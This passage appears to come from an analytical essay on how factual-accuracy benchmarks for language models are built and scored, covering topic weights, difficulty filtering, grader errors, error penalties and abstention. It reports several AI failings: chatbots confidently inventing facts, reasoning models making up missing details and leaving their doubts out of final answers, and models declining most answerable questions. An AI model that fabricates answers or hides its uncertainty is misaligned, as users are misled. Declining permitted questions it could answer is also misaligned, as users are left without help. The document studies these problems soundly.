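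FactBench still differs greatly from SimpleQA. Its prompts cover 150 topics and usually call for a long response rather than a single name or date. SimpleQA's designers gave up that range to make grading easier, and Wei and colleagues say it is an open question whether a model that is good at short answers is also good at long ones.

### How topic weights change a ranking

Suppose two models, A and B, each answer 100 questions on sport and 100 on health. Model A gets 60 sport questions and 30 health questions right, while model B gets 40 and 45. If w is the weight given to health, each model's weighted accuracy is (1 − w) × its accuracy on sport + w × its accuracy on health.

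| Weight of health | Model A | Model B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.0% | 42.5% | A |
| 57% | 42.9% | 42.9% | Tie |
| 70% | 39.0% | 43.5% | B |

Model B overtakes model A once health counts for more than four-sevenths of the total, even though neither model's answers change. A designer who writes 100 questions on each topic has chosen the weights in the first row, perhaps without thinking about it. The weights in the last row would better suit a clinic that has little use for sport.

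Real models also have different strengths. When Jackson and colleagues published their results, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 led in business, and xAI's Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. A smaller model, Grok 4 Fast, came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall.

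The culture that questions draw on can matter as much as their subject. Ko and colleagues wrote 938 questions that follow SimpleQA's rules but concern Korea, such as who appears on the 50,000-won banknote. They decided against translating SimpleQA because many of its questions come from English-speaking culture. The ranking of models on the Korean set differed substantially from their ranking on SimpleQA. A small Korean model, Kanana 1.5-8B, correctly answered 27.7 per cent of the questions, compared with 15.6 per cent for Meta's much larger Llama 3.1-70B. The best score, 31.6 per cent, went to a model from Naver, the company where most of the researchers work, which is a reason for some caution about the exact order but doesn't explain Kanana's lead over Llama.

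Publishing results by topic would solve part of the problem, because readers could then apply their own weights, but each topic would need enough questions. Artificial Analysis has publicly released a tenth of its questions, and Jackson and colleagues warn that this sample is too small to give reliable results for single domains.

### Filtering for difficulty

Designers remove easy questions because a question that every model answers correctly cannot help rank them. Older sets such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions became too easy for comparing the best models. But when designers select questions because models fail on them, the error rate no longer indicates how often a model is wrong in ordinary use.

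Let K be the share of candidate questions that the designers keep. A model's error rate on all the candidates is then:

K × error rate on the kept questions + (1 − K) × error rate on the discarded questions

Suppose people ask 10,000 questions, 9,000 of them easy and 1,000 hard. A model gets 2 per cent of the easy ones and 60 per cent of the hard ones wrong, which makes 780 errors, a rate of 7.8 per cent. A benchmark designer then keeps only 450 of the easy questions and 900 of the hard ones. If the model does as well as before on each kind, it gets 549 of these 1,350 wrong, a rate of 41 per cent.

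A model's error rate on the questions a benchmark keeps is not enough to calculate its error rate on the questions people ask. The calculation also requires the share of questions the designer discarded and the model's error rate on them. For SimpleQA, even these numbers would not be enough, because the candidate questions were never a sample of what people ask. The high error rate of o4-mini on SimpleQA is therefore compatible with either a very low or a fairly high error rate in everyday conversation.

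Haas and colleagues report that models with access to tools such as web search answer nearly every question in SimpleQA Verified correctly. A user whose chatbot looks things up will therefore see far fewer errors on such questions than the published scores suggest.

Comparisons between models remain partly valid after filtering, even if the rates mean little on their own. Wei and colleagues were concerned that questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models might be easy for others, so they also tested Anthropic's models, which scored poorly too. This shows that the questions are hard in general, but a filter can still put some models at a disadvantage.

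SimpleQA Verified offers some evidence of this. When Haas and colleagues had to choose among similar questions, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. GPT-4o's F-score was 3.5 points lower on the new set than on SimpleQA, and two later Claude models, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, dropped by 4.0 and 4.4 points. Claude Opus 4 scored slightly higher than the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 on the full SimpleQA, but five points lower on the new set.

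A likely explanation is that the filter selected for gaps in GPT-4o's knowledge and gaps that the newer Claude models share with their predecessor. That explanation is incomplete, because Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better on the new set even though the filter also used an older Gemini model. The corrected labels and the new balance of topics may also have changed the scores.

### The truth objection

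Goldman admitted that the V-value of a practice is hard to calculate without knowing which beliefs are true. Olsson calls this the truth objection. Goldman replied that a clear definition is worth having even if it is hard to apply. A company, for instance, benefits from spelling out the qualifications for a job even if the best applicant is hard to identify.

Olsson thinks the comparison counts against Goldman. If a company could never tell whether any applicant met its requirements, it would have wasted its time writing them down. He responds that an evaluator often doesn't need to know the answer. Suppose somebody asks a friend who is a meteorologist whether it will rain tomorrow. The friend is normally as likely to be right if it will rain as if it will stay dry. Asking her is therefore an equally good practice either way, and an evaluator can say so today. Olsson calls such practices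 truth invariant and thinks most of the practices epistemologists discuss are of this kind.

Some practices are not. A friend who always predicts rain is an excellent source on wet days and a terrible one on dry days. Many medical tests are also better at detecting a disease than at ruling it out, or the reverse. For these cases Olsson proposes an average weighted by how probable each answer is:

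V-value of the practice = P(p) × its V-value if p is true + P(not-p) × its V-value if p is false

The evaluator still needs to know only how common the disease is, not whether a particular patient is ill. Olsson cites an estimate that 0.3 per cent of adults in western and central Europe had HIV.

This answers the objection only if the evaluator already knows how reliable the practice is. People usually find out whether a meteorologist is reliable by comparing her past forecasts with the weather. A benchmark similarly provides a language model's track record on questions with known answers, from which evaluators can estimate how the model will do on questions whose answers they don't know. The estimate will be good only if the two sorts of question are alike in the ways that affect the model's accuracy.

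Language models also seem to be a poor example of a truth-invariant source. They learn from what people have written, so they are more likely to be right when the popular answer is true than when it is a misconception. TruthfulQA exploits this weakness. Suppose that the popular answer is true for 95 per cent of the questions people ask, and that a model is right 98 per cent of the time on those questions and 40 per cent of the time on the rest. If value is measured by the chance of being right, Olsson's formula gives 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.40, or about 0.95. The same model would score around 40 per cent on a benchmark made up entirely of misconceptions. Both figures are correct, but neither is much use to someone who doesn't know how common misconceptions are among the questions they plan to ask.

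### Settled and unsettled questions

Most designers deal with the truth objection by including only questions that are already settled. SimpleQA's writers could not ask who Meredith's partner is in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* without specifying a season, because the answer might change with a new one. Every question also had to be answerable by the end of 2023.

These restrictions on questions make the grading much more trustworthy, but they exclude many of the questions people most need help with. For example, rules on benefits change from year to year, and some depend on where a person lives. People may also disagree about what a fair answer to a political question would include.

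Full Fact's benchmark covers such questions. Full Fact found that the models answered many of them accurately and that none repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive topics, but it also found failures that SimpleQA could not have revealed. Chatbots sometimes gave outdated figures or policies as if they were current, and several described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. SimpleQA's trainers would have had to rewrite a question about such rules to name the nation and the year, which would have given a model no opportunity to leave out the qualification. A member of the public who doesn't know that the rules differ is unlikely to mention where they live.

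Full Fact's benchmark depends on its staff's judgement of what makes a good answer. They wrote the benchmark answers and marked the responses by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and "civic responsibility", which includes balance on questions that matter to democracy. According to Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, it applies the same editorial standards to politicians and the media. A reader who thinks Full Fact's judgement on asylum policy is slanted will not accept its marks on that subject, and a second trainer could not settle the disagreement by citing a web page. Full Fact has published its questions and answers, so critics can see what they are disputing. The benchmark has only 22 questions, so it is better for finding kinds of failure than for estimating how common they are.

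Asking the same question every day also shows whether a chatbot's answer changes, which most benchmark scores can't show. Jackson and colleagues put their questions to each model once, after finding that the overall index barely changed when they ran the test ten times on some models. But a total can stay steady while individual answers change, as long as the gains and losses cancel out. These changes can matter a great deal to someone who asks once and acts on the answer, even though they don't affect how the models rank.

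Even when a question has a settled answer, someone has to decide what that answer is. Wikipedia was one of the sources for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, and the second most common source was Fandom, a site where fans write about films, games and television. Between them, the two trainers had to find pages on at least two different websites. This guards against one site's mistakes, but less so if one site copied from the other.

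Reliance on the web could also bias the scores in the models' favour. Developers train models on large amounts of web text, so a model may have learned the same mistake that the trainers found there. The scoring would then reward its false answer and penalise a model that had learned the truth from a better source.

### Errors in answer keys and graders

To estimate how many of SimpleQA's reference answers are faulty, Wei and colleagues gave 1,000 randomly chosen questions to a third trainer. The automated grader marked 56 of this trainer's answers as wrong, and the researchers examined each one:

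| Cause of the mismatch | Answers |
|---|---|
| The grader had marked a correct answer as wrong | 15 |
| The third trainer had answered only part of the question | 7 |
| The third trainer had misread the source | 6 |
| The question or the reference answer was faulty | 28 |

The researchers used the last row to estimate that about 3 per cent of the benchmark is wrong. Some questions were ambiguous, for example about whether a distance between two cities was by road or by air. For others, reputable sources disagreed, for example about when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve. One question had two correct answers, because John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was on show at the same exhibition in 2014 and 2015. The estimate assumes that the grader never passed a wrong answer, since the researchers looked only at the answers it had failed.

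Haas and colleagues found more problems. They removed 145 of the 1,218 questions they had after balancing the topics, or 12 per cent, because the question was unclear or the sources conflicted. They also corrected some answers and kept the questions. Their figure is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because they compared more sources and had already selected for difficulty.

Selecting for difficulty tends to raise the share of questions with wrong reference answers. If the reference answer is wrong, a correct answer will be marked wrong, so the question will look hard and pass the filter. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong reference answers and that a model answers 80 per cent of the others correctly. A filter that keeps only the questions the model appears to get wrong will keep all 30 faulty questions (assuming that the model's answers don't match the wrong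 reference answers) and 194 sound ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 3 per cent to 13 per cent.

An error rate of 3 per cent matters little when the best models get half of the questions right. It matters much more as scores approach 100 per cent, because a model that answered every question correctly would still be marked wrong on most of the faulty ones. Some of the remaining differences between models would then come from which of them happen to give the same wrong answers as the key.

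The grader also makes errors. Although Wei and colleagues almost always agreed with the verdicts they read on models' responses, more than a quarter of the answers that the grader failed in the table above were correct. But most of the third trainer's answers were right, so even a small tendency to fail correct answers would produce a large share of the failures. The 15 mistakes amount to 1.5 per cent of all 1,000 answers.

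Haas and colleagues looked for grading errors by having the grader mark each response ten times, with its randomness turned up, and reading the responses whose marks varied most. One problem was the grading of numerical answers. A model had answered that 2,111,532 people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the original grader marked this wrong because the reference figure is 2,111,578. The new version gives the grader an acceptable range for each numerical answer. The range is about 1 per cent either way for medium-sized quantities and 5 per cent for very large ones, but small counts must match exactly.

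Graders' instructions can also be inconsistent. Jackson and colleagues instruct their grader that a number must be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer, but they give 1.75 metres as an example of a correct answer when the reference is 1.73. They chose their grader, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, because it agreed with human markers more closely than three other models did, but they give no error rate for it or for the reference answers. They acknowledge that GPT-5's role in writing the questions might favour related models.

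Grading rules can change a model's score. On SimpleQA Verified, accepting a range of numbers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. Other models probably gained as well, so the change is a bigger problem for someone who wants to know how often a model is right than for someone choosing between two models.

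## How much worse an error is than ignorance

Anyone can avoid error completely by believing nothing. William James emphasized this in *The Will to Believe* (1896), arguing that people who want knowledge have two aims, to believe truth and to avoid error, and that a policy that serves one may harm the other.

James was answering the English mathematician W. K. Clifford, who had argued in 1877 that it is always wrong to believe something on insufficient evidence. James thought this ranked avoiding error above gaining truth, and he compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle for ever to avoid getting hurt. He didn't think evidence could show which aim matters more, and he put the choice down to temperament. But he agreed that people should usually wait for the evidence when nothing urgent depends on having an opinion, as in most of science. He reserved belief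 ahead of the evidence for momentous decisions that a person cannot put off.

Later philosophers quantified the choice between the two aims. In *Gambling with Truth* (1967), Isaac Levi described an inquirer who weighs relief from doubt against the risk of error. Suppose a question has n possible answers, all equally informative, and exactly one is true. The inquirer can settle on one answer, narrow the list, or leave every answer open. Levi gives a list of m answers a score of 1 − qm/n if it includes the truth and −qm/n if it doesn't, where q is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for bolder inquirers. Keeping one more answer on the list lowers the score by q/n but raises the chance of including the truth by that answer's probability. The inquirer therefore maximizes the expected score by ruling out every answer whose probability is below q/n.

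For example, a detective gives four suspects probabilities of 55, 30, 10 and 5 per cent. With q = 1 the cut-off is 25 per cent, so the detective rules out the last two. With q = 0.1 the cut-off is 2.5 per cent, so all four remain under suspicion.

A benchmark that follows OpenAI's grading instructions gives no credit for a shortlist. If the inquirer must give one answer or none, Levi's measure favours answering when the probability of being right exceeds 1 − q + q/n. For the boldest inquirer (q = 1), this threshold is 1/n, which is both the chance that a random guess is right and the V-value of having no idea. It is 50 per cent for a yes-or-no question and about 0.3 per cent for a birthday. A more cautious inquirer with q = 0.5 would want to be 75 per cent sure on the yes-or-no question and 50 per cent sure of the birthday.

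Kenny Easwaran's *Dr. Truthlove* (2016) uses a simpler set of values that fits benchmarks better. A true belief scores R, a false belief scores −W, and having no opinion scores 0. Someone who maximizes their expected total will believe a proposition whenever its probability is above W/(R + W). Kevin Dorst used similar reasoning in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy* (2019) to defend the Lockean view that people should believe whatever they are confident enough of. Dorst lets the required confidence vary with the proposition and the context, unlike a benchmark with one fixed penalty.

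### From a penalty to a threshold

Benchmark scoring is Easwaran's calculation with R = 1 and W = L, the error penalty. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p. Abstaining earns 0. Answering is better on average when:

p − (1 − p)L > 0, which is the same as p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the answering threshold, t. Somebody who starts from a threshold can recover the penalty with L = t/(1 − t).

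| Error penalty (L) | Answering threshold (t) | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Accuracy |
| 1 | 50% | Net score, Goldman's three-state scheme |
| 3 | 75% | Tests by Kalai and colleagues |
| 9 | 90% | Example from Wei and colleagues |

Goldman's scheme belongs in the second row because moving from a false belief to no opinion adds as much value as moving from no opinion to a true belief. Under accuracy, a wrong answer scores the same as no answer, so even a guess with a one-in-a-million chance of being right raises the expected score.

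It also follows that a model's total is positive only if its score on correct given attempted is above t. Wei and colleagues note that with a penalty of 9 a model would have to get at least 90 per cent of its attempts right, and none of the eight they tested on SimpleQA came close. They thought a fixed penalty was the one single-number score without a loophole, but they conceded that its size is somewhat arbitrary and depends on the use. Their counts show how much the size matters. These are the points that four of their models would earn per 100 questions:

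| Model | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 42.7 | −5.4 | −390 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | −22.6 | −509 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | −7.2 | −296 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | −13.6 | −168 |

Claude 3 Sonnet scores highest of the eight models with a penalty of 9, even though it got fewer than 6 per cent of the questions right. It ranks first because it attempted only a quarter of them. When every model is wrong on more than half of its attempts, scores under a high penalty mostly reflect how few questions each model attempts.

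### The F-score's hidden threshold

The F-score has no stated penalty for errors, but it implies one, because a guess is expected to raise a model's score only if its chance of being correct is more than half the current score. Wei and colleagues report an F-score of 8.2 per cent for Claude 3 Haiku, which could therefore gain from any guess with more than about a 4 per cent chance of being correct. For o1-preview, with an F-score of 44.8 per cent, the threshold was about 22 per cent. If a correct answer earns one point and an abstention earns zero, these thresholds correspond to error penalties of about 0.04 and 0.29 points.

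The confidence threshold also rises as the model improves during development, but it can never pass 50 per cent because an F-score cannot exceed 1. A developer who believes that an error does more harm than a correct answer does good therefore cannot express that belief with an F-score.

### How the penalty reorders current models

Jackson and colleagues adopted a fixed penalty of 1. When they launched AA-Omniscience in 2025, only three models had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that always abstained would have scored zero and ranked fourth of 36. Jackson and colleagues regard this as a limitation of the metric but a rare problem in practice, because even the model that abstained most attempted 42 per cent of the questions.

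A silent model places fourth because the scoring counts an error as exactly as bad as a correct answer is good, and very few models were right more often than wrong. The ranking looks absurd, and anyone who finds it unacceptable has a reason to lower the penalty for these questions. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, got 39 per cent right and about 49 per cent wrong, for a net score of about −10. With a penalty of 0.5 it would have scored about 14, well above the silent model's zero.

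Models have since improved a lot. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 of the benchmark, which drops questions that had become too easy and adds new ones. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard at the start of November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 per cent, but came third on net score with 46. The difference means it got about 22 per cent of the questions wrong.

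Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives its accuracy as 58 per cent and its hallucination rate as 11 per cent. Since that rate is a share of the 42 per cent of responses that were not correct, Carbon got between 4 and 5 per cent of all questions wrong. The same arithmetic gives approximate figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and for Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon's predecessor:

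| Model | Right | Wrong | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | 2 | −130 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 65 | 48 | 14 | −88 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4.5% | 58 | 54 | 45 | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 48 | 46 | 42 | 30 |

Fable gives 10 more correct answers than Carbon per 100 questions, and between 17 and 18 more wrong ones. Carbon scores higher than Fable once the penalty for a wrong answer passes a point somewhere between 0.5 and 0.6 (the published figures are too rounded to be more exact). This makes Fable the better model for someone who would accept an answer with a 30 per cent chance of being right, and Carbon the better one for someone who would want at least 40 per cent. Argon scores higher than Carbon once the penalty passes roughly 4, which means wanting at least an 80 per cent chance of being right. Each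 of these three models is the best of the four under some reasonable view of how bad errors are.

These comparisons hold the models' answers fixed, and Artificial Analysis had told every model to answer only if confident. If it had told them to guess, Carbon would probably have got more than 58 per cent right, and Fable's lead in the L = 0 column might have shrunk. New releases will probably also change the order. By 18 November, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon ranked in the top three for overall ability, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

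### The incentive to guess

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that scoring by accuracy is a main reason models still hallucinate, because it rewards guessing. They asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. Each gave a different wrong answer, and none expressed uncertainty. The answers included a closed-end investment fund and "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

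The argument begins with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. A model can learn spelling rules from examples, but it cannot work out a stranger's birthday from other people's, because birthdays follow no pattern. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate on such facts after pretraining will be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because they appear often.

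The proof by Kalai and colleagues compares writing an answer with judging one. A model that assigns probabilities to possible answers can also classify them, by treating the likely ones as valid and the rest as errors. The proof shows that the model's error rate when writing answers is at least about twice its error rate when classifying them. When nothing distinguishes a true birthday from a false one, the model misclassifies many answers, so it must also write many errors, even if its training text contains no falsehoods.

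Later stages of training can reduce these errors, for instance by teaching a model to abstain, but scoring by accuracy gives developers no reason to do this. Whatever a test-taker believes about a question, at least one possible answer has some chance of being correct. Abstaining has no chance of earning a point, so it is never the best response. This holds for any test-taker, including a student in an exam without negative marking.

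The ten evaluations that Kalai and colleagues checked for such scoring came from four well-known leaderboards in mid-2025. They included tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and programming. In SWE-bench, for example, a model has to fix a fault in real software, and admitting that it can't find a fix scores the same as submitting one that doesn't work.

WildBench was the only evaluation that gave any credit for uncertainty. In it, a language model grades responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. The instructions award 3 or 4 points to a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair response that contains factual errors or hallucinations, so "I don't know" could score less than a confident mistake. Kalai and colleagues inferred this from the instructions and did not test it.

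They conclude that new hallucination benchmarks will achieve little while the main scoreboards reward lucky guesses. At least one prominent scoreboard now counts errors. The October 2026 version of Artificial Analysis's overall index of model ability gives 10 per cent of the weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5 per cent to "non-hallucination".

If non-hallucination means 100 per cent minus the hallucination rate, this combination can lower a model's score when it answers one more question correctly. Suppose Claude Fable 5.1 turned one abstention in every 100 questions into a correct answer. It would gain 0.10 of a point on the index for accuracy. But its 22 errors would now be a share of 31 non-correct responses instead of 32, so its hallucination rate would rise from about 69 to 71 per cent, and it would lose 0.11 of a point. With a fixed penalty for each error, the same change would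 always raise the score.

### Telling the model the penalty

The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise errors, an idea they trace to work on pattern recognition from 1970, and to state the penalty in the question. They call such a question an open rubric. With a net score, for instance, the question would end with a note that correct answers earn 1, incorrect answers earn −1, and the model should abstain if it is less than 50 per cent likely to be right. Under a closed rubric, the model is given only the question, so it has to behave the same way whatever the scoring.

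An evaluator can state the rule in either of two ways. One is to say that an error costs 3 points. The other is to say that an error earns nothing and an abstention earns 75 per cent of the credit. Both have a threshold of 75 per cent. Kalai and colleagues used the second wording because it is easier to understand, and a small check suggested that the choice made little difference. (With an abstention worth 50 per cent, it is Goldman's three-state scheme exactly.)

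They then tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple way of reducing errors. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice. In the consistency check, the same model looked at its two answers. If it judged them consistent, the first answer stood, and otherwise the response became an abstention. The table gives the average score per question:

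| Model | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| with check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| with check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| with check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| with check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

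The check lowers every model's accuracy, as the first column shows. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro got 71 per cent right and had a net score of 0.43 (second column), so it got 28 per cent wrong. With the check, it got 61 per cent right and only 9 per cent wrong. It lost 10 correct answers per 100 questions but avoided 19 errors, which is worthwhile at any penalty per error above about 0.53. A developer who looked only at accuracy would still reject the check.

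With open rubrics, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including L = 0. This supports the proposal less strongly than it might seem to, because the instructions at L = 0 told the models never to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a prompt that picked the better of the two answers. It is not surprising that this beats a single attempt. The check also helped under closed rubrics at L = 1. Most of the change in incentives comes from penalising errors at all, and developers could do that without telling the model.

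The benefit of telling the model the penalty is easier to see in the rows without the check. When the question stated a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, so the models adapted their behaviour to the rule at least to some extent.

Kalai and colleagues also repeated the comparison between GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. Under a closed rubric, GPT-5-mini again had the lower accuracy, 16.0 per cent against 20.6, and left 63.2 per cent of the questions unanswered. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini had the higher accuracy, 21.8 per cent against 20.2. Its lower accuracy under the closed rubric was therefore due to abstention, since it could answer at least as many of the questions correctly as o4-mini.

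The same figures show that GPT-5-mini's earlier abstentions were sensible. Under the new instruction, it attempted about 62 more questions in every 100 and got about 6 more right. If its other answers stayed as accurate as before, a little over 9 per cent of its extra guesses were correct. Anyone who thinks an error is more than about a tenth as bad as a correct answer is good would prefer that the model had not made those guesses.

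The results were much worse at higher penalties. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four of the larger models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better to abstain every time. A score below zero at L = 9 means that fewer than 90 per cent of a model's answers were right, although it had been told to answer only if it was more than 90 per cent sure. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. They either overestimated their chances of being right or failed to follow the rule, and we can't tell which from the totals alone.

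### Whether one penalty can fit every question

Stating the penalty makes a test fair to the model, but someone still has to choose its size. Kalai and colleagues point out that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models only rank the outcomes, placing a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking rules out a penalty of zero (L = 0) but allows any positive penalty, whether 0.01 or 1,000.

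They also give reasons to think the right penalty varies. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the number of people a lift can carry. The penalty can even vary between wrong answers to the same question, because overstating the lift's capacity is more dangerous than understating it.

A made-up case shows what goes wrong when one threshold covers both kinds of question. Suppose people ask a model 100 questions about acronyms and 100 about lifts. The model has a 40 per cent chance of being right about each acronym and an 80 per cent chance for each lift, and its confidence matches these chances. The true penalty for an error is 0.25 points for an acronym and 9 points for a lift. Answering the acronym questions is then worth 100 × (0.4 − 0.6 × 0.25) = 25 points, and answering the lift questions is worth 100 × (0.8 − 0.2 × 9) = −100 points.

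| Threshold | Questions answered | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | Both kinds | −75 |
| Between 40% and 80% | Lifts only | −100 |
| Above 80% | Neither | 0 |
| 20% for acronyms, 90% for lifts | Acronyms only | 25 |

No single confidence threshold gives a better result than never answering. Moderate thresholds, including the net score's 50 per cent, give the worst result, because the model abstains on questions where a mistake would be harmless and answers those where a mistake would be dangerous.

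A single penalty is less of a problem for scoring answers that a model has already given. The total is correct if the penalty equals the average harm from that model's errors. Two models can therefore share a penalty if their errors are equally serious on average, even when the questions differ in their stakes. The comparison fails if one model makes most of its mistakes about acronyms and the other about lifts. Both might get 60 questions right and 10 wrong and have the same net score, though the first would be far safer to use.

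Weighting beliefs by people's interest in a topic, as Fallis proposes, doesn't change the threshold for answering. If a question counts ten times as much, a correct answer earns 10 points and an error loses 10L, so the model should answer under the same conditions as before. The threshold rises only if the penalty for an error grows relative to the reward for a correct answer.

For the same reason, high stakes do not always call for caution. A walker cut off by the tide might ask which of two paths leads off the beach. A wrong answer could be fatal, but so could staying put, so the walker should take even a doubtful answer. The penalty for a question like this is close to zero. James defended bold belief for decisions of this kind. The lift is different because a person who doesn't know its capacity can take the stairs.

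A strict veritist could reply that all these examples concern practical harm. The injuries in an overloaded lift, like the bomb that Fallis's teenager learns to make, would then count in an overall judgement of the model but not in its veritistic value, which would depend only on truth, error and ignorance. Goldman's scheme does treat every question alike in this way. The reply makes a single penalty coherent, but it leaves little support for any particular number, since the usual reasons for preferring one penalty to another are about consequences. It also makes the score less useful to a hospital or a building manager choosing a model.

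Reporting results at several penalties would let such buyers pick the one that suits their work, and Kalai and colleagues recommend testing models across a range. But they concede that users rarely give a model a confidence threshold, so closed rubrics are closer to real conversations. A chatbot asked about a lift has to infer that a mistake would be serious. Kalai and colleagues suggest that closed questions with penalties suited to their context could test this ability, though evaluators would first have to agree on how bad each mistake is.

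## What an abstention means

The formulas so far give every abstention the same value. But a model can leave a question unanswered for several reasons, and these put the user in quite different positions.

### Kinds of abstention

| Reason for giving no answer | Example | Is the user left ignorant? |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact | A stranger's birthday | Yes |
| The question leaves out a necessary detail | The right dose for a dog of unstated weight | Yes, until the user supplies the weight |
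| Nobody knows the answer | Whether there is life on Europa, a moon of Jupiter | Yes, like everyone else |
| The answer depends on taste | Which of two films is better | No, since there is no truth to miss |
| The question assumes something false | When Marie Curie won her third Nobel Prize (she won two) | No, but the user holds a false belief |
| The developer's policy forbids an answer | How to make a bomb | Yes |

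In Goldman's sense, a person is ignorant when they have no belief about a question that has a true answer. A policy refusal therefore leaves the user as ignorant as an honest "I don't know" does, even if the model could have answered correctly. Even a refusal to help Fallis's teenager make a bomb counts as a veritistic loss. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, recommends leaving such refusals to safety benchmarks because they would distort a capability score.

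The question about Curie is different because the user already believes something false. The best response gives no date and points out the mistake, which improves the user's beliefs more than many correct answers do. A plain "I don't know" would leave the mistake uncorrected.

Graders usually ignore these distinctions. On AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues label a response "not attempted" whether the model admits it lacks the knowledge or says it needs more context. This does little harm if every question is clear, but some of SimpleQA's were not. A model that responded to one of them by asking whether the distance was by road or by air would have received no credit, though that was probably the best response available.

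A response graded "not attempted" can also contain a false claim. A model may call a question unanswerable when it does have an answer, and a user who believes this may stop looking. The grading instructions in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) separate responses that call a question unanswerable from other abstentions.

### Questions that nobody should answer

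Every question in SimpleQA is supposed to have an answer, so abstaining is never the best possible response. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, combines 20 datasets containing over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly, along with others that it should. The reasons for abstaining include unknown answers, false premises, missing details, unclear intentions, matters of opinion and events too recent for the model to have learned about. The benchmark excludes policy refusals.

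A response counted as an abstention if it avoided a definite answer, for instance by expressing uncertainty or pointing out a false premise. A small language model graded the responses and agreed with human labels on 88 per cent of a sample. The main measure was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the tested model abstained. A model that never answered would have perfect recall, so the researchers also checked how often models abstained when they should have answered, which was generally rare.

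The study tested 20 models, the newest from early 2025. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Model size made almost no difference. Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did about as well on average as the version with 8 billion.

Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that the reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less on average. In one test, the researchers took school maths problems and deleted everything before the final question. The reasoning models often made up the missing information and solved the resulting problem. Their written reasoning often included doubts that their final answers left out.

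This seems to conflict with OpenAI's 2024 SimpleQA results, in which its early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, left more questions unattempted than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI suggested that the models might be using their reasoning to recognise when they did not know an answer. The two findings could both be right, because noticing that one can't recall a date is a different skill from noticing that a maths problem lacks a number, and training on problems that always have solutions might well weaken the second skill. But OpenAI's evidence here comes from only two pairs of models, and all four are now old.

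### What a model knows and when it speaks

Models also differ greatly in how readily they answer questions that do have answers. When Epoch AI asked models the questions in SimpleQA Verified with no further instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82 per cent of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2 per cent. Epoch AI reports accuracy as a share of all the questions, so Haiku could not have scored above 18 per cent, however many of the declined questions it could have answered correctly.

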